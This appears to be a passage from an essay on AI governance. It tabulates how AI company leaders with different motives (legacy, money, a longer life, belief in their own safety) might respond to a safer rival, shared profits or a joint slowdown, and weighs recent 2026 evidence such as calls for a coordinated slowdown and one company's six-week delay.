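The table compares how we would expect leaders with different motives to behave in three situations. We assume that each leader has only one strong motive, though real leaders will have several, and that he otherwise values his own life about as much as most people do.

| Main motive | A rival is clearly safer | All companies will share the profits equally | All companies can slow down together |
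|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy: credit for a good AI | Competes, unless stepping aside would bring more credit | Still wants to be first | Agrees, especially if he keeps his place in the race |
| Legacy: comfort in a disaster of his own | Competes only if the comfort is very great | Still wants to be first | Less willing than other leaders |
| Money | Competes if winning pays enough | No longer needs to be first | Agrees if the profits will survive the delay |
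| A longer life | Steps aside | No effect | Agrees if the delay cuts the risk enough, but less readily if he is old or ill |
| Belief that he is the safest | Steps aside once he is convinced | No effect | Agrees if he trusts the others to comply |

Most of the recent evidence belongs in the last column. Leaders with almost any of these motives might call for a joint slowdown, so the appeals of September and November 2026 are only modest evidence, mainly against comfort in a disaster. Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence because the company did not wait for others.

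The first column separates the motives better, but leaders have avoided it by claiming that their own company is the safest or by leaving the question open. The second column could distinguish money from credit, but no leading company has yet offered its rivals an equal share. For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on a leader's own account of why he is racing, and a leader who wants a place in history has a strong incentive to say he is trying to cure disease or keep AI out of worse hands.
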